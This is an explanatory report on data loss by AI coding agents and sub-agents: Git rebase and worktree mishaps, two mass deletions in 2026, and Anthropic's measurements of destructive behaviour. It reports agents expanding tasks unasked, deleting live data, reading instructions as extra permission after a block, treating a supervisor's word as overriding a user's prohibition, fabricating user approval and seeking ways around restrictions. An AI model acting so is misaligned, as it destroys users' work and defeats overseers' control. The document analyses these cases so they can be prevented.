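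In the same April release, GSD added checks for deletions that run before merging. Most of its protections are still instructions that a model has to follow. One group of them applied only if `.git` was a file, as it is in a linked worktree, so an executor that had used `cd` to move into the main repository, where `.git` is a folder, silently skipped them. GSD now records the worktree's location at the first commit and compares the current location with it before each later commit.

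A user can test worktree isolation on a throwaway repository. *Claude Code Subagents Sharing a Worktree*, an article on the blog of the software vendor Aident, proposes a test with two small files and two sub-agents, each assigned to one file. The test passes only if each agent stays in its own worktree, the parent branch doesn't change, and each commit contains only the assigned file. Aident warns that one clean run doesn't prove a fault is gone.

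### A reset wrongly blamed on Claude Code

An earlier report on the same tracker, issue 40710, mistakenly blamed Claude Code for data loss. *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) brought the report to the forum Hacker News on 29 March 2026. Every ten minutes, something was resetting the reporter's project to match the remote, destroying all uncommitted changes to tracked files. The report blamed Claude Code partly because process monitoring ten times a second had found no Git process around the time of the resets.

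One commenter found no code in Claude Code that ran such a reset and guessed that the user had scheduled a recurring prompt. Another objected that Git commands are fast enough to finish between two readings of the monitor. The reporter then traced the resets to a tool of their own that was running locally for testing, rather than to Claude Code or a scheduled prompt. When the tool's settings pointed at a local working folder, it reset that folder each time it checked the remote.

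The correction came the next day, but the original claim had already spread. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, a blog post of 30 March, treated the resets as a Claude Code bug and a symptom of agents having too much access to files. Its advice to use a lock so that only one session can commit at a time is still sensible.

The reflog records each move of a branch with a time and usually the operation, but not which program initiated it. The reporter of issue 45108 could use it to establish that the commits had arrived by fast-forward, but the reporter of issue 40710 couldn't have used it to identify which program ran the reset. For that, one commenter suggested replacing the `git` command with a small wrapper that logs every call before passing it on. A wrapper can also log the calling program, though it misses programs that use a Git library or call the original command by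 its full path.

Issue 45108 gives better reason to connect the deletions with the sub-agents, because the deletions were in the same commits as the assigned work. The cause is still unclear. Claude Code may have chosen the wrong starting commit, GSD may have moved the branch without its files, or the model may have staged more than it should have. Each cause needs a different fix, so anyone investigating such a loss should save the sub-agent's transcript and the reflog before repairing the branch.

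## Uncommitted work lost between a sub-agent and its parent

The blog post *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes how, on 15 September 2026, a main agent deleted work that its sub-agent had just finished. The sub-agent added 25 post drafts to a file that Git tracked, created 26 media files that Git didn't track, and reported success. Meanwhile, the main agent was resolving a rebase conflict in the same working tree. It finished the rebase with `git rebase --skip`, as Git's own hint suggests. The command deleted all 25 drafts but left the media files intact.

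Rulestack recovered the drafts from a copy that the sub-agent had left outside the repository. The commit that restored them added 37 lines to the file and removed 12. The net gain of 25 lines matches the number of drafts, but the 12 removals show that the restore also changed or deleted existing lines. Whole-file restores are worth checking for this, because the copy may be older than other people's edits.

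Rulestack reconstructed the timeline from the Git history and a run log, and the post includes no outside confirmation. The mechanism is easy to confirm, however, because reproducing it requires only Git.

### The loss, step by step

In rulestack's reproduction, three `echo` commands stand in for the sub-agent. A throwaway repository holds `README.md`, with one line of text, and `stock.jsonl`, with one row of data. Another clone changes the line in `README.md` and pushes the change. The command `git pull --rebase` fetches the remote's commits and replays the local ones on top. It stops with a conflict if the local clone has committed a different change to the same line. The `echo` commands then append three rows to `stock.jsonl`, and the parent skips the conflicting commit.

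| Step | `README.md` on disk | `stock.jsonl` on disk | `stock.jsonl` in the index | `stock.jsonl` in the last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | Local text | 1 row | 1 row | 1 row |
| `git pull --rebase` stops | Both texts, with conflict markers | 1 row | 1 row | 1 row |
| Sub-agent appends three rows | Both texts, with conflict markers | 4 rows | 1 row | 1 row |
| Parent runs `git rebase --skip` | Remote text | 1 row | 1 row | 1 row |

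The sub-agent had neither staged nor committed the new draft rows, so Git had no object to restore them from. The parent hadn't meant to touch them. Git can still restore the `README.md` commit that the parent chose to skip, because it remains in the reflog.

The media files survived because Git had never tracked them. According to a commit message for Git's *rebase* command, a 2021 change stopped its reset code from ever removing untracked files.

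### Why skipping one commit resets every file

Git's manual describes `git rebase --skip` in one line about skipping the current patch, with no mention of uncommitted edits. The option has run a hard reset since Hommey (2007) added one in *Do git reset --hard HEAD when using git rebase --skip*, reasoning that someone who bypasses a conflicting commit doesn't want to care about the state of the working tree. Until then, Git's own test of the option ran the reset separately beforehand. Git's developers kept the built-in reset when they later rewrote rebase in C. A fix by Schindelin shows that the new code stops with "could not discard worktree changes" if the reset fails.

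Hommey's reasoning works well for one person working alone. Git normally refuses to start a rebase while tracked files have uncommitted changes, so anything uncommitted during a conflict usually comes from the conflict itself. This inference fails when a second agent can write to the same files, because the uncommitted changes may include that agent's work.

The drafts were lost because the sub-agent added them while the conflict was open. If it had added them before the pull, Git would have refused to start the rebase, and if it had added them after the skip, they would have stayed in the file. An agent may need several minutes to resolve a conflict, and Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default, so a sub-agent can edit files during that time.

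The parent's other options had problems too:

- `git rebase --abort` also runs a hard reset, so it would have deleted the drafts.
- `git rebase --continue` would have refused to run because of the unstaged drafts. But its error message talks about unresolved merge conflicts, which wouldn't have told the parent that another agent was writing.
- `git rebase --quit` would have kept the drafts. According to Git, it ends the rebase without changing the index or the working tree. It also doesn't return to the original branch, so the parent would have had more work to do.

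### Two ordinary actions

Unlike P's sub-agent and the GSD executors, this sub-agent removed nothing, and its report was true when sent. The parent used a standard option to finish a rebase. Neither a clearer brief about the drafts nor a rule against deleting files would have prevented the loss. The missing information was that two agents were using the same working tree, which neither Git nor Claude Code's ordinary file tools tracked.

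UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a test for whether two tasks can safely run at the same time. If R is the set of files a task reads and W the set it writes, tasks A and B are independent only when both of these hold:

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅

In other words, neither task may write a file that the other reads or writes. In the reproduction, the sub-agent edits `stock.jsonl` and the parent edits `README.md`, but the parent also runs `git rebase --skip`, which can rewrite any tracked file. The parent's W therefore covers the whole project, and a plan that lists only the files each agent means to edit will wrongly show the tasks as independent.

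An agent can also make a small loss larger when it tries to repair conflicting edits. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a thread on Cursor's forum, parallel sub-agents made overlapping edits in one working tree. An agent then attempted a repair with destructive Git commands and wiped uncommitted work, including policy files that nobody had ever committed. A reply on Cursor's behalf attributed the problem to Cursor rather than the user's setup, because Cursor didn't coordinate which sub-agent could write where and its Auto-Run setting let the repair proceed without asking the user.

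### One writer at a time

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent write to a working tree at a time. The parent could have finished the rebase before starting the sub-agent, or waited for the drafts before pulling. This is slower and loses much of the benefit of running agents in parallel. The sub-agent could instead return its drafts as text for the parent to save, but then all 25 would take up space in the parent's context, which delegation is often meant to avoid.

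Agents can also take turns automatically by using a lock. UT Austin recommends creating a folder with `mkdir` as the lock, because the operating system creates it in one indivisible step. If two agents try to create the same folder, one succeeds and the other has to wait or choose another task. Checking for a lock file and then creating it would be less safe, because both agents could check before either creates the file.

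Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that claimed tasks by writing text files into a shared folder, `current_tasks/`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another. These locks covered tasks, not files, but each agent also had its own clone in its own container, so another agent's reset could not discard its uncommitted edits.

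The claims worked less well when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel, so the agents could work on bugs in different files.

Task claims alone would not have saved rulestack's drafts, because "write posts" and "finish the rebase" are different tasks and both agents would have obtained their claims. The lock has to cover the working tree, at least while an agent runs a command that can rewrite all of it. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes a later two-hour session, in November, in which two `mkdir` locks made sub-agents take turns whenever their writes might conflict.

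An agent that crashes can leave its lock behind and block all the others. An expiry time fixes that, but if it is too short, a second agent may start writing while the first is still working. A lock also doesn't stop a program that doesn't check it, or a user who types a Git command by hand.

### Separate worktrees and earlier commits

The parent's hard reset would not have touched the sub-agent's files if the two had used separate worktrees. Anthropic's training lesson *Parallel sessions and subagents* describes each parallel session as working in its own worktree. It presents a sub-agent as a helper inside one session, where sharing a working tree is the default.

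Each worktree needs its own copy of the project's files, often including large build folders. Lasn's *Agent Git worktrees eat your disk; residue-cli clears safe ones* shows worktrees from one project taking up 14.8 GB. Removing a worktree can also lose data. Lasn put an ignored `.env` file, which often contains passwords, into an otherwise clean worktree and ran `git worktree remove`. Git deleted the file without a warning and reported success.

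A worktree also doesn't save anything by itself. In *the worktree that ate my novel*, kody-w (2026) describes seven agents that each had to write 20,000 to 40,000 words of prose in a worktree. The output was lost with the worktree, and kody-w calls it unrecoverable. Two hours earlier, in the same session, kody-w had written the rule that would have prevented the loss.

Committing before each handover protects the content. The parent commits its changes before it starts a sub-agent, and the sub-agent commits before it reports back. The sub-agent can include the commit ID in its report so the parent can check that the work exists.

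In the September case, an ordinary commit would have failed, because Git refuses to commit while a file has an unresolved conflict. But the sub-agent would have learned from the error that something else was happening in the tree. It could also still have run `git add` on the drafts file. The skip would then have removed the rows from disk and from the index, but `git fsck` could have found the copy that `git add` stored.

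Automatic commits fill the history with half-finished work, and they can go wrong while no one is watching. In spikelab's *claude code ate my repo*, one hook (a program that runs automatically at a set point) staged each file Claude edited, and another committed whatever was staged. When the repository's index went missing, the first hook created a new one containing a single file. The second committed it, and Git recorded the project's other 875 files as deleted. The previous commit still contained them, so this was less serious than losing uncommitted work.

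Automatic snapshots can avoid cluttering the history. Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood* describes a tool that saves the agent's changes to a separate local branch, instead of the user's own, whenever the agent finishes a turn. The tool finds changed files by searching the session transcript for editing-tool calls, so it may miss a file that an agent changed with a shell command. A snapshot at the end of the parent's turn could also miss drafts that the parent deleted during that turn.

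### A guard on history commands

Rulestack's remedy includes a guard script to run instead of a bare `git pull --rebase`. Such a guard checks the working tree and blocks commands that rewrite history if uncommitted work is at risk.

The same rule can be a written instruction. Amolith's published instructions for rebasing tell agents to ask the user what to do if there are uncommitted changes. Dubey (2026), in *Claude Code Git*, argues for putting such rules in hooks instead, because a hook runs whether or not the model follows the instruction. Dubey's company maintains more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes with Claude Code, often with several sessions open at once, and kept seeing agents do things that Git allows but the company's rules forbid.

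A check at the start of the rebase would not have been enough here, because the tree was still clean. Git's pre-rebase hook has the same limitation. The guard has to check again before `--skip` or `--abort`, and it can't simply insist on a clean tree, because an unresolved conflict already counts as a change. `git status --short` separates the two in the reproduction:

```
UU README.md
 M stock.jsonl
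```

`UU` marks the conflict, while an `M` in the second column marks an unstaged edit. The guard can allow `UU` and refuse to continue if there is an `M` in that column. It would still miss a sub-agent's edit to `README.md`, because that file would show `UU` with or without the edit.

A hook could also block sub-agents from editing tracked files while a rebase is stopped. It could detect this by checking `.git` for a folder named `rebase-merge` or `rebase-apply`. The hook would still have to let the parent resolve the conflict. The sub-agent would lose some time, but its drafts would not go into a file that the parent was about to reset.

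Git's `--autostash` option is a weaker substitute for a guard. It stores uncommitted changes before a rebase and reapplies them afterwards, so it doesn't cover anything an agent writes in between. Reapplying old edits to newer files can also cause conflicts. *the agents json wipe* (kody-w, 2026) describes running `git pull --rebase` while five agents were writing to the same repository. Git reapplied the stashed changes on top of the agents' commits, which left conflicts in six files. Kody-w resolved them, ran the tests and pushed, but the next morning the file that should have held 136 agent profiles was empty.

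Even a well-timed guard leaves a short gap between its check and the Git command, during which another agent can write. A lock prevents this if every agent uses it and the guard holds it from before the check until the command ends.

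## Two mass deletions in August and September 2026

In August 2026, a Claude model deleted a developer's home directory (the folder that holds a user's files and settings) while testing a script meant to make deletion safe. A month later, news sites reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files while replacing an old test folder. In both cases the agents knew which files to protect, unlike P's sub-agent, which had deleted a file without knowing what it was for. Their mistakes were in clean-up code they had written.

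### A deletion test on a real home directory

In *Bad news*, a thread on X, Sebastien Guillemot (2026) describes how his agents kept filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. He asked Claude Fable, a more capable model than Anthropic's Opus models, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` that a script would later empty. Fable warned that an agent left open for a week could lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect running agents. Guillemot replied that the script felt over-complicated.

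Fable then started an adversarial review that Guillemot hadn't asked for, looking for ways to make its design fail. During the review, Anthropic's safety classifiers (automated checks on what the model reads and writes) switched the work to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symlink in `/tmp` (a pointer to another file or folder) could cause a deletion to remove data elsewhere. So it wrote a delete script meant to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete the home directory.

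The worry about symlinks was reasonable, because `rm -rf /tmp/link/*` deletes the contents of whatever folder `link` points to, even though `rm -rf` doesn't follow a symlink that it finds inside a folder. But the test was dangerous because it used a folder that Guillemot needed to keep.

The accounts differ on what failed. Guillemot says that the sandbox didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the script correctly identified both `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous to delete, but that the test's clean-up step then deleted the home directory because the code used the same variable name for the test and the clean-up. The article doesn't give a source for this detail. It may come from the terminal output in Guillemot's first post, which Campbell (2026) reposted on Mastodon and described as explaining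 the mistake.

The actual script isn't public, but a few lines of constructed pseudocode show how such an error can happen:

```
target = make_folder("/tmp/test-1")        # scratch folder
for target in ["/tmp", HOME]:              # same name, new values
    expect_refusal(safe_delete(target))    # passes both times
force_delete(target)                       # clean-up
```

The clean-up line is meant to delete `/tmp/test-1`, but the loop has reassigned `target` twice. In Python or a shell script, the variable keeps its last value after the loop, which here is the home directory. Both safety checks pass, and then the clean-up line deletes the home directory. Calling `safe_delete` in that line would have prevented this, because the guard the test had just checked would have blocked the deletion.

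Using a different name for the scratch folder would fix these four lines, but the test can be made more robust. One function decides whether a path may be deleted, and another deletes it. The test can pass the real home directory to the first function, which only returns yes or no, and call the second only on a scratch folder. Python's `TemporaryDirectory` also stores the path of the folder it created and removes that folder, so the clean-up doesn't depend on a variable that other code can change.

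### Clean-up mistakes in other tools

OpenAI found a similar mistake in Codex, its own coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, Codex had full access to the computer and no sandbox. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Two constructed lines of shell code are enough to do this:

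```
HOME=/tmp/test-1 ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The assignment on the first line applies only to `./run-tests`. By the second line, `HOME` again means the user's real home directory.

Other cases were simpler. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac in December 2025. It ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Opus 5 mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

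A bug in an ordinary test usually produces a wrong result that someone can correct. Clean-up code deletes whole folders, often with options that suppress prompts and errors, so a wrong path can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The deletion is also hard to detect in advance, because a command like `./run-tests` doesn't show that the script deletes anything, and a permission check would have to inspect the script itself.

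In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, so that it asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable it can't resolve from context. Neither Guillemot nor Tom's Hardware says which permission mode he was using, or whether the deletion was in a command or inside a script, so it is unclear whether this rule could have helped him.

### Which agent deleted the home directory

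Guillemot writes only that Fable decided to trigger a review. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent ran a new copy of itself to check its work. If that is right, the copy was a sub-agent to which the main agent had delegated at least the review. Neither account says whether the main agent or the copy ran the test that caused the deletion.

If the copy ran it, a reviewer went beyond finding faults and started writing and testing a fix, and giving it only tools for reading files would have prevented the loss. If the main agent ran it, the reviewer contributed at most the warning about symlinks, and the agent that deleted the files had talked to Guillemot itself. In that case the loss is weak evidence about the effects of missing context. Guillemot could probably find out which agent ran it, because the session logs survived.

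Either way, the agent had expanded the task. Guillemot had complained that a script was too complicated, and the agent responded with a review, a second script and a test of that script, none of which he had requested.

### The change of model

Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Fable and everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they look for offensive cybersecurity, much potentially dangerous biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on developing AI models, but not file deletion. Tom's Hardware says the harness treated the script as risky, but the adversarial review seems more likely to have triggered the classifiers, because searching for a link that makes a program delete the wrong files looks a lot like searching for a security exploit.

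Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the second step, in which Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request. Anthropic's current rules send such requests from Fable directly to Opus 4.8, so they don't quite explain why Guillemot's session switched to Opus 5 first. The rules may have been different in August, or the two switches may have had different triggers.

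Claude reruns a blocked request on a less capable model in the same conversation, so the switch doesn't lose context the way delegation to a fresh sub-agent does. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the request or choose another model.

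Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch contributed to the deletion, because Fable is better at coding and might have noticed the reused variable. This is conjecture, since neither account mentions anyone giving both models the same task, and Opus 4.8 was the model that noticed the symlink problem. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 have also deleted home directories by mistake, so stronger models can still make this kind of error, though perhaps less often. Someone could test the idea by restarting the session from just before the switch many times with each model, on disposable virtual machines, and counting the deletions.

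In November 2026, Anthropic changed what happens when safeguards flag a sub-agent. If the user has chosen to be asked about each model switch, the sub-agent now stops instead of continuing on another model, so a flagged reviewer would stop before a weaker model could take over its work. After safeguards stop a sub-agent, Claude Code tells the main agent to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user. Previously, the main agent could end up doing the work itself.

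### What Guillemot recovered

Tom's Hardware reports that 700 GB of data was deleted, including a week's work, and that Guillemot stopped the process too late but recovered most of the data. The junk he had wanted to remove was in `/tmp`, outside the home directory, so it was still there.

Many of his files were on GitHub. Fragments of others survived in Git data, worktrees, session logs, `/tmp` and the files of Nix, a package manager. Guillemot had Codex piece these together with disk recovery. Session logs can contain the text of files that an agent has read or written, but that text may be older than the last version on disk. Neither account includes a count of the files that were missing or out of date afterwards. Guillemot still had to rebuild a development environment that he had used for years.

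Dagens PS's *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* gives the same sequence of events, but it relies on Guillemot's thread and Tom's Hardware, so it doesn't confirm either.

### A test copy with links to live files

The September case is harder to check because the developer's Reddit post is gone. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, called the deletion alleged and noted that the post had already been removed. Later reports give more detail but rely on the same post.

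According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment called a "mirror".

The old mirror contained 614 junctions that pointed to the developer's live files. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder on the same computer, so opening a file through it opens the file in the other folder. The developer may have used junctions to avoid copying large amounts of data, a common reason to link folders.

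Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that Claude Code wrote a Python script to remove the old mirror. The script was protected against following symlinks, but it followed the junctions and deleted the files behind them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror and 48,218 were live. The agent noticed afterwards and told the developer: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

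### How a junction gets past a path check

Suppose a script is allowed to delete only files in `C:\mirror`. It checks that each path starts with `C:\mirror\` and refuses to enter symlinks. The folder `C:\mirror\data` is a junction to `C:\live\data`.

| Path the script sees | Starts with `C:\mirror\`? | Symlink? | Actual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\mirror\app.py` | Yes | No | `C:\mirror\app.py` |
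| `C:\mirror\data` | Yes | No, a junction | `C:\live\data` |
| `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv` | Yes | No | `C:\live\data\prices.csv` |

All three paths pass both checks, even though deleting the last one removes a live file. The path check compares only text, which doesn't show where a junction leads. The symlink check misses the junction because Windows treats junctions and symlinks as different kinds of link. In Python, `os.path.islink()` returns false for a junction, and version 3.12 added a separate function, `os.path.isjunction()`. The distinction is easy to miss, and a French news report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the script's failure to certain "symbolic links" in Windows.

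A safe removal treats every link as something to delete, and never as a folder to enter:

1. Before entering a folder, the script checks whether it is a link of any kind. Windows marks both junctions and symlinks as reparse points, so one check can cover both.
2. If it is a link, the script removes only the link. The Windows command `rmdir` does this for a junction if it runs without the `/s` option, which deletes a folder's contents.
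3. For everything else, the script finds the actual location and stops if that lies outside the approved folder.

Since version 3.8, Python's standard function for deleting a folder, `shutil.rmtree`, has not deleted the contents of junctions. An agent that writes its own deletion loop has to include this protection itself.

A trial run that only listed files would also have helped if it had shown their actual locations. Paths beginning with `C:\mirror\` would have looked harmless, although a total of 55,550 files for a mirror of 7,332 might have made someone suspicious.

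The job may not have needed a deletion. Claude Code could have renamed the old mirror and built the new one next to it. Renaming a folder changes one entry on the disk and doesn't affect the files that its junctions point to. The developer could have deleted the old mirror later, once the new one worked and there was time to check for links.

### The same fault in worktree removal

Claude Code's own clean-up had a similar bug until that summer. Before version 2.1.205, removing a worktree on Windows could also delete a folder outside it if a subfolder of the worktree contained a junction or symlink to that folder. Claude Code now deletes the link and keeps the folder, according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*.

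Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.205* (2026) dates that version to 8 July 2026, 11 weeks before TechRadar's first report of the September case. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) described the bug as a data-loss risk at the time. The bug could easily affect sub-agents, because each may get its own worktree, and developers sometimes link a large shared folder into several worktrees to save disk space.

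The fix couldn't have prevented the loss of live files in September. It changes how Claude Code removes a worktree, but the deleted mirror was a test folder, and a script written by the model removed it. The documentation includes no guarantee about such scripts. A user on an older version should update before letting Claude Code remove worktrees that contain links, and should still check any removal script the model writes.

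### What was left of the repository

According to Centrum.cz, the script also deleted `objects` (the stored files and commits), `refs` (the branch names) and `logs` (the reflog) from the project's `.git` folder. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths. It holds only identifiers for the files' contents, so Git could list the missing files but not restore them.

The index may have survived because of how the mirror was built. Junctions can point only to folders, and `objects`, `refs` and `logs` are folders, while the index is a single file. If the mirror had its own `.git` folder with junctions to those three folders, the script would have emptied the live folders and left the live index alone. None of the reports confirms this.

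The developer therefore had to look outside the damaged repository. People on Reddit suggested file-recovery software and Windows Shadow Copy, which keeps earlier versions of files if it is switched on. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* reports that there was no firm information on how much the developer recovered.

### Whether the 11 jobs were sub-agents

None of the reports says that sub-agents did the 11 repair jobs. Centrum.cz reports that Claude Code did them one after another, which could mean that a single agent worked through a list or that a main agent started sub-agents in turn. The message to Craig doesn't show whether sub-agents were involved either, because a main agent could have made the mistake itself or passed on a sub-agent's report.

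If one agent did all the work, faulty clean-up code caused the deletion and delegation had nothing to do with it. If a sub-agent ran the last job, the main agent might have known about the junctions and left them out of the brief. But the script's protection against symlinks suggests that whichever agent wrote it had already considered links, so a warning just to "watch out for links" might not have changed the result. The brief would have had to mention junctions by name or tell the agent not to delete the old mirror.

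## How often models take destructive actions

The deletions described so far show how agents lose data but not how often, because people rarely report sessions in which every file survived. AI developers can calculate a rate from their own tests, where they can count every run, and they publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two tests of destructive behaviour. Anthropic released the model in April 2026, only to selected partners and only for defensive cybersecurity. The company built the tests after staff who used earlier versions saw them take reckless actions to reach a user's goal.

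### A simulated production system

In one test, the model takes over a half-finished task on a simulated production system, where another model invents the output of each command. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions, so a destructive shortcut looks attractive. The model fails if it acts destructively, for example by disrupting other users or services. It also fails if it is ineffective, meaning that it refuses before it has found a real obstacle or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. Without this second category, a model that refused every task would get a perfect score.

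Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3 per cent of the time and was ineffective another 0.5 per cent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, compares the total of 0.8 per cent with 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Because these totals combine both kinds of failure, and some of the older models' failures may have been refusals, they don't show how much less often Mythos Preview acted destructively. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved significantly on all earlier models in both categories.

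The 0.3 per cent rate applies to scenarios designed to provoke a destructive action. Most coding sessions don't include such situations, so their rate could be much lower. It could also be higher if real sessions contain dangers missing from the scenarios.

### Real sessions, resumed just before the mistake

For its other test, Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as forcing a Git operation, deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each transcript just before that action, gave the earlier part to a model as its history, and had the model produce one new action, a method called resampling. A model's output is partly random, so the same history can lead to a different action each time. Another model then judged whether the new action was clearly destructive, borderline or harmless.

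According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25 per cent of these trials and Opus 4.6 in 40–48 per cent. These rates are far above 0.3 per cent because each trial starts at a point where a model has already gone wrong once. They are still below 50 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal.

A model can rarely delete things by mistake overall, yet often do so again when a tester resamples the sessions where it happened. Suppose a model works on 1,000 tasks. In 990 of them it has a 0.1 per cent chance of deleting something it shouldn't, and in the other ten the chance is 50 per cent. It will make about six such deletions on average, an overall rate of 0.6 per cent, and about five will come from the ten risky tasks. A tester who resamples only the sessions with deletions will therefore mostly resample risky tasks, and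 will see another deletion about 42 per cent of the time.

This selection can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose a second model also has ten risky tasks but shares only five of them with the first. Its overall rate is the same 0.6 per cent, but on the first model's transcripts it deletes something only about 21 per cent of the time, so it looks twice as safe.

Anthropic partly addressed this by using transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Some of the Mythos transcripts came from earlier versions of the model, so even that set may somewhat favour the final version.

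Anthropic used similar transcripts to study why an earlier version of Mythos Preview went ahead with destructive actions. It did so less often when it reasoned about the action first. The researchers then strengthened or weakened patterns in the model's internal activity. Strengthening patterns associated with calm led to less reasoning and more destructive actions, while strengthening those associated with caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. A separate comparison found that destructive actions were slightly less common after the model's later training than before it, while overeager actions were more common.

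Anthropic also checked whether models disclose their destructive actions. In about 2,300 sessions per model, an investigator model set up scenarios and a judge model scored the tested model's behaviour. Some earlier models did not fully disclose a destructive action, but Anthropic found no such case in the final Mythos Preview. That is a reason for a main agent to rely on a sub-agent's report, although a sub-agent can disclose only the damage it has detected. P's sub-agent, for example, sincerely reported "no data loss" without having compared the files.

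### A more destructive successor

The next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with a longer form of resampling, in which the model could take up to eight actions after the cut. In preliminary trials, the first destructive action came after the eighth action in fewer than 2 per cent of runs.

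Commands that read a file returned the original file where possible. In all other cases, a model simulated the results from a written description of the environment, which kept them consistent between trials. Anthropic took transcripts from several Claude models and averaged the results to reduce the selection effect. The judge scored the actions from 0 to 10 without seeing the model's reasoning.

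Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and both were more likely to than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. It bypassed safeguards and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8. These differences were statistically significant, but they are differences in average scores and can't be used to estimate how many more deletions to expect.

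Anthropic's broader audit had a similar result. It measured "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, though much better than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A good average score also doesn't rule out serious mistakes, since Opus 4.8 wrote the delete script in the session where Guillemot lost his home directory.

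Anthropic adds that destructive behaviour remains rare in absolute terms and that it flags 1–2 per cent of sessions, apparently ordinary internal ones. This is its closest figure to a rate for everyday work. But it is hard to convert into a rate of data loss, because the category includes actions that may not delete anything, such as bypassing a Git hook. Anthropic's employees may also give their agents riskier or more complicated work than most users do.

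### Permission that the user never gave

Anthropic also monitors most of its internal use. It found that after an automatic check had blocked a command as unauthorised, Mythos 5 sometimes read its instructions as granting more permission than they did. In one case, the model argued that a user's request to publish an HTML document also allowed it to overwrite a separate Markdown file. In another, a sub-agent cited an instruction from its supervising agent as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had acknowledged that a person had told them not to.

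Unlike the lost constraints described earlier, the prohibition in the case of the running job did reach the sub-agent. A complete brief would not have helped if the sub-agent thought its supervisor could override the user. Claude Code's warning about approvals claimed in a sub-agent's report would not have helped either, because here the claimed approval came from the supervisor.

Early users also reported rare cases in which Mythos 5 hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. In one monitored session, it generated a false user message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. In less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, Anthropic found Mythos Preview starting sub-agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended.

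Overly liberal readings of the user's instructions also occurred in less than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is usually a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds, so the rate per session can be much higher. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent and completions were independent, a session with 200 completions would have about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one such reading.

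### The effect of an explicit warning

Telling a model to be cautious seems to help it avoid destructive actions. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 100 coding tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to do exactly what the user asked, stop if anything was unclear, and get explicit approval for destructive or irreversible operations. One of six scores measured whether the agent avoided commands such as `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard` and a force push unless it had taken appropriate care. With the prompt, Mythos Preview "almost always avoids irreversible operations".

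The prompt contains several instructions, so the test doesn't show which of them made the difference. The prompt also forbids any command the user hasn't explicitly requested, which would rule out much of what people use coding agents for. During training, Anthropic saw the model look for ways around restrictions in about 0.2 per cent of episodes, and prompts telling it not to didn't always stop it.

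### Continuation audits by outside researchers

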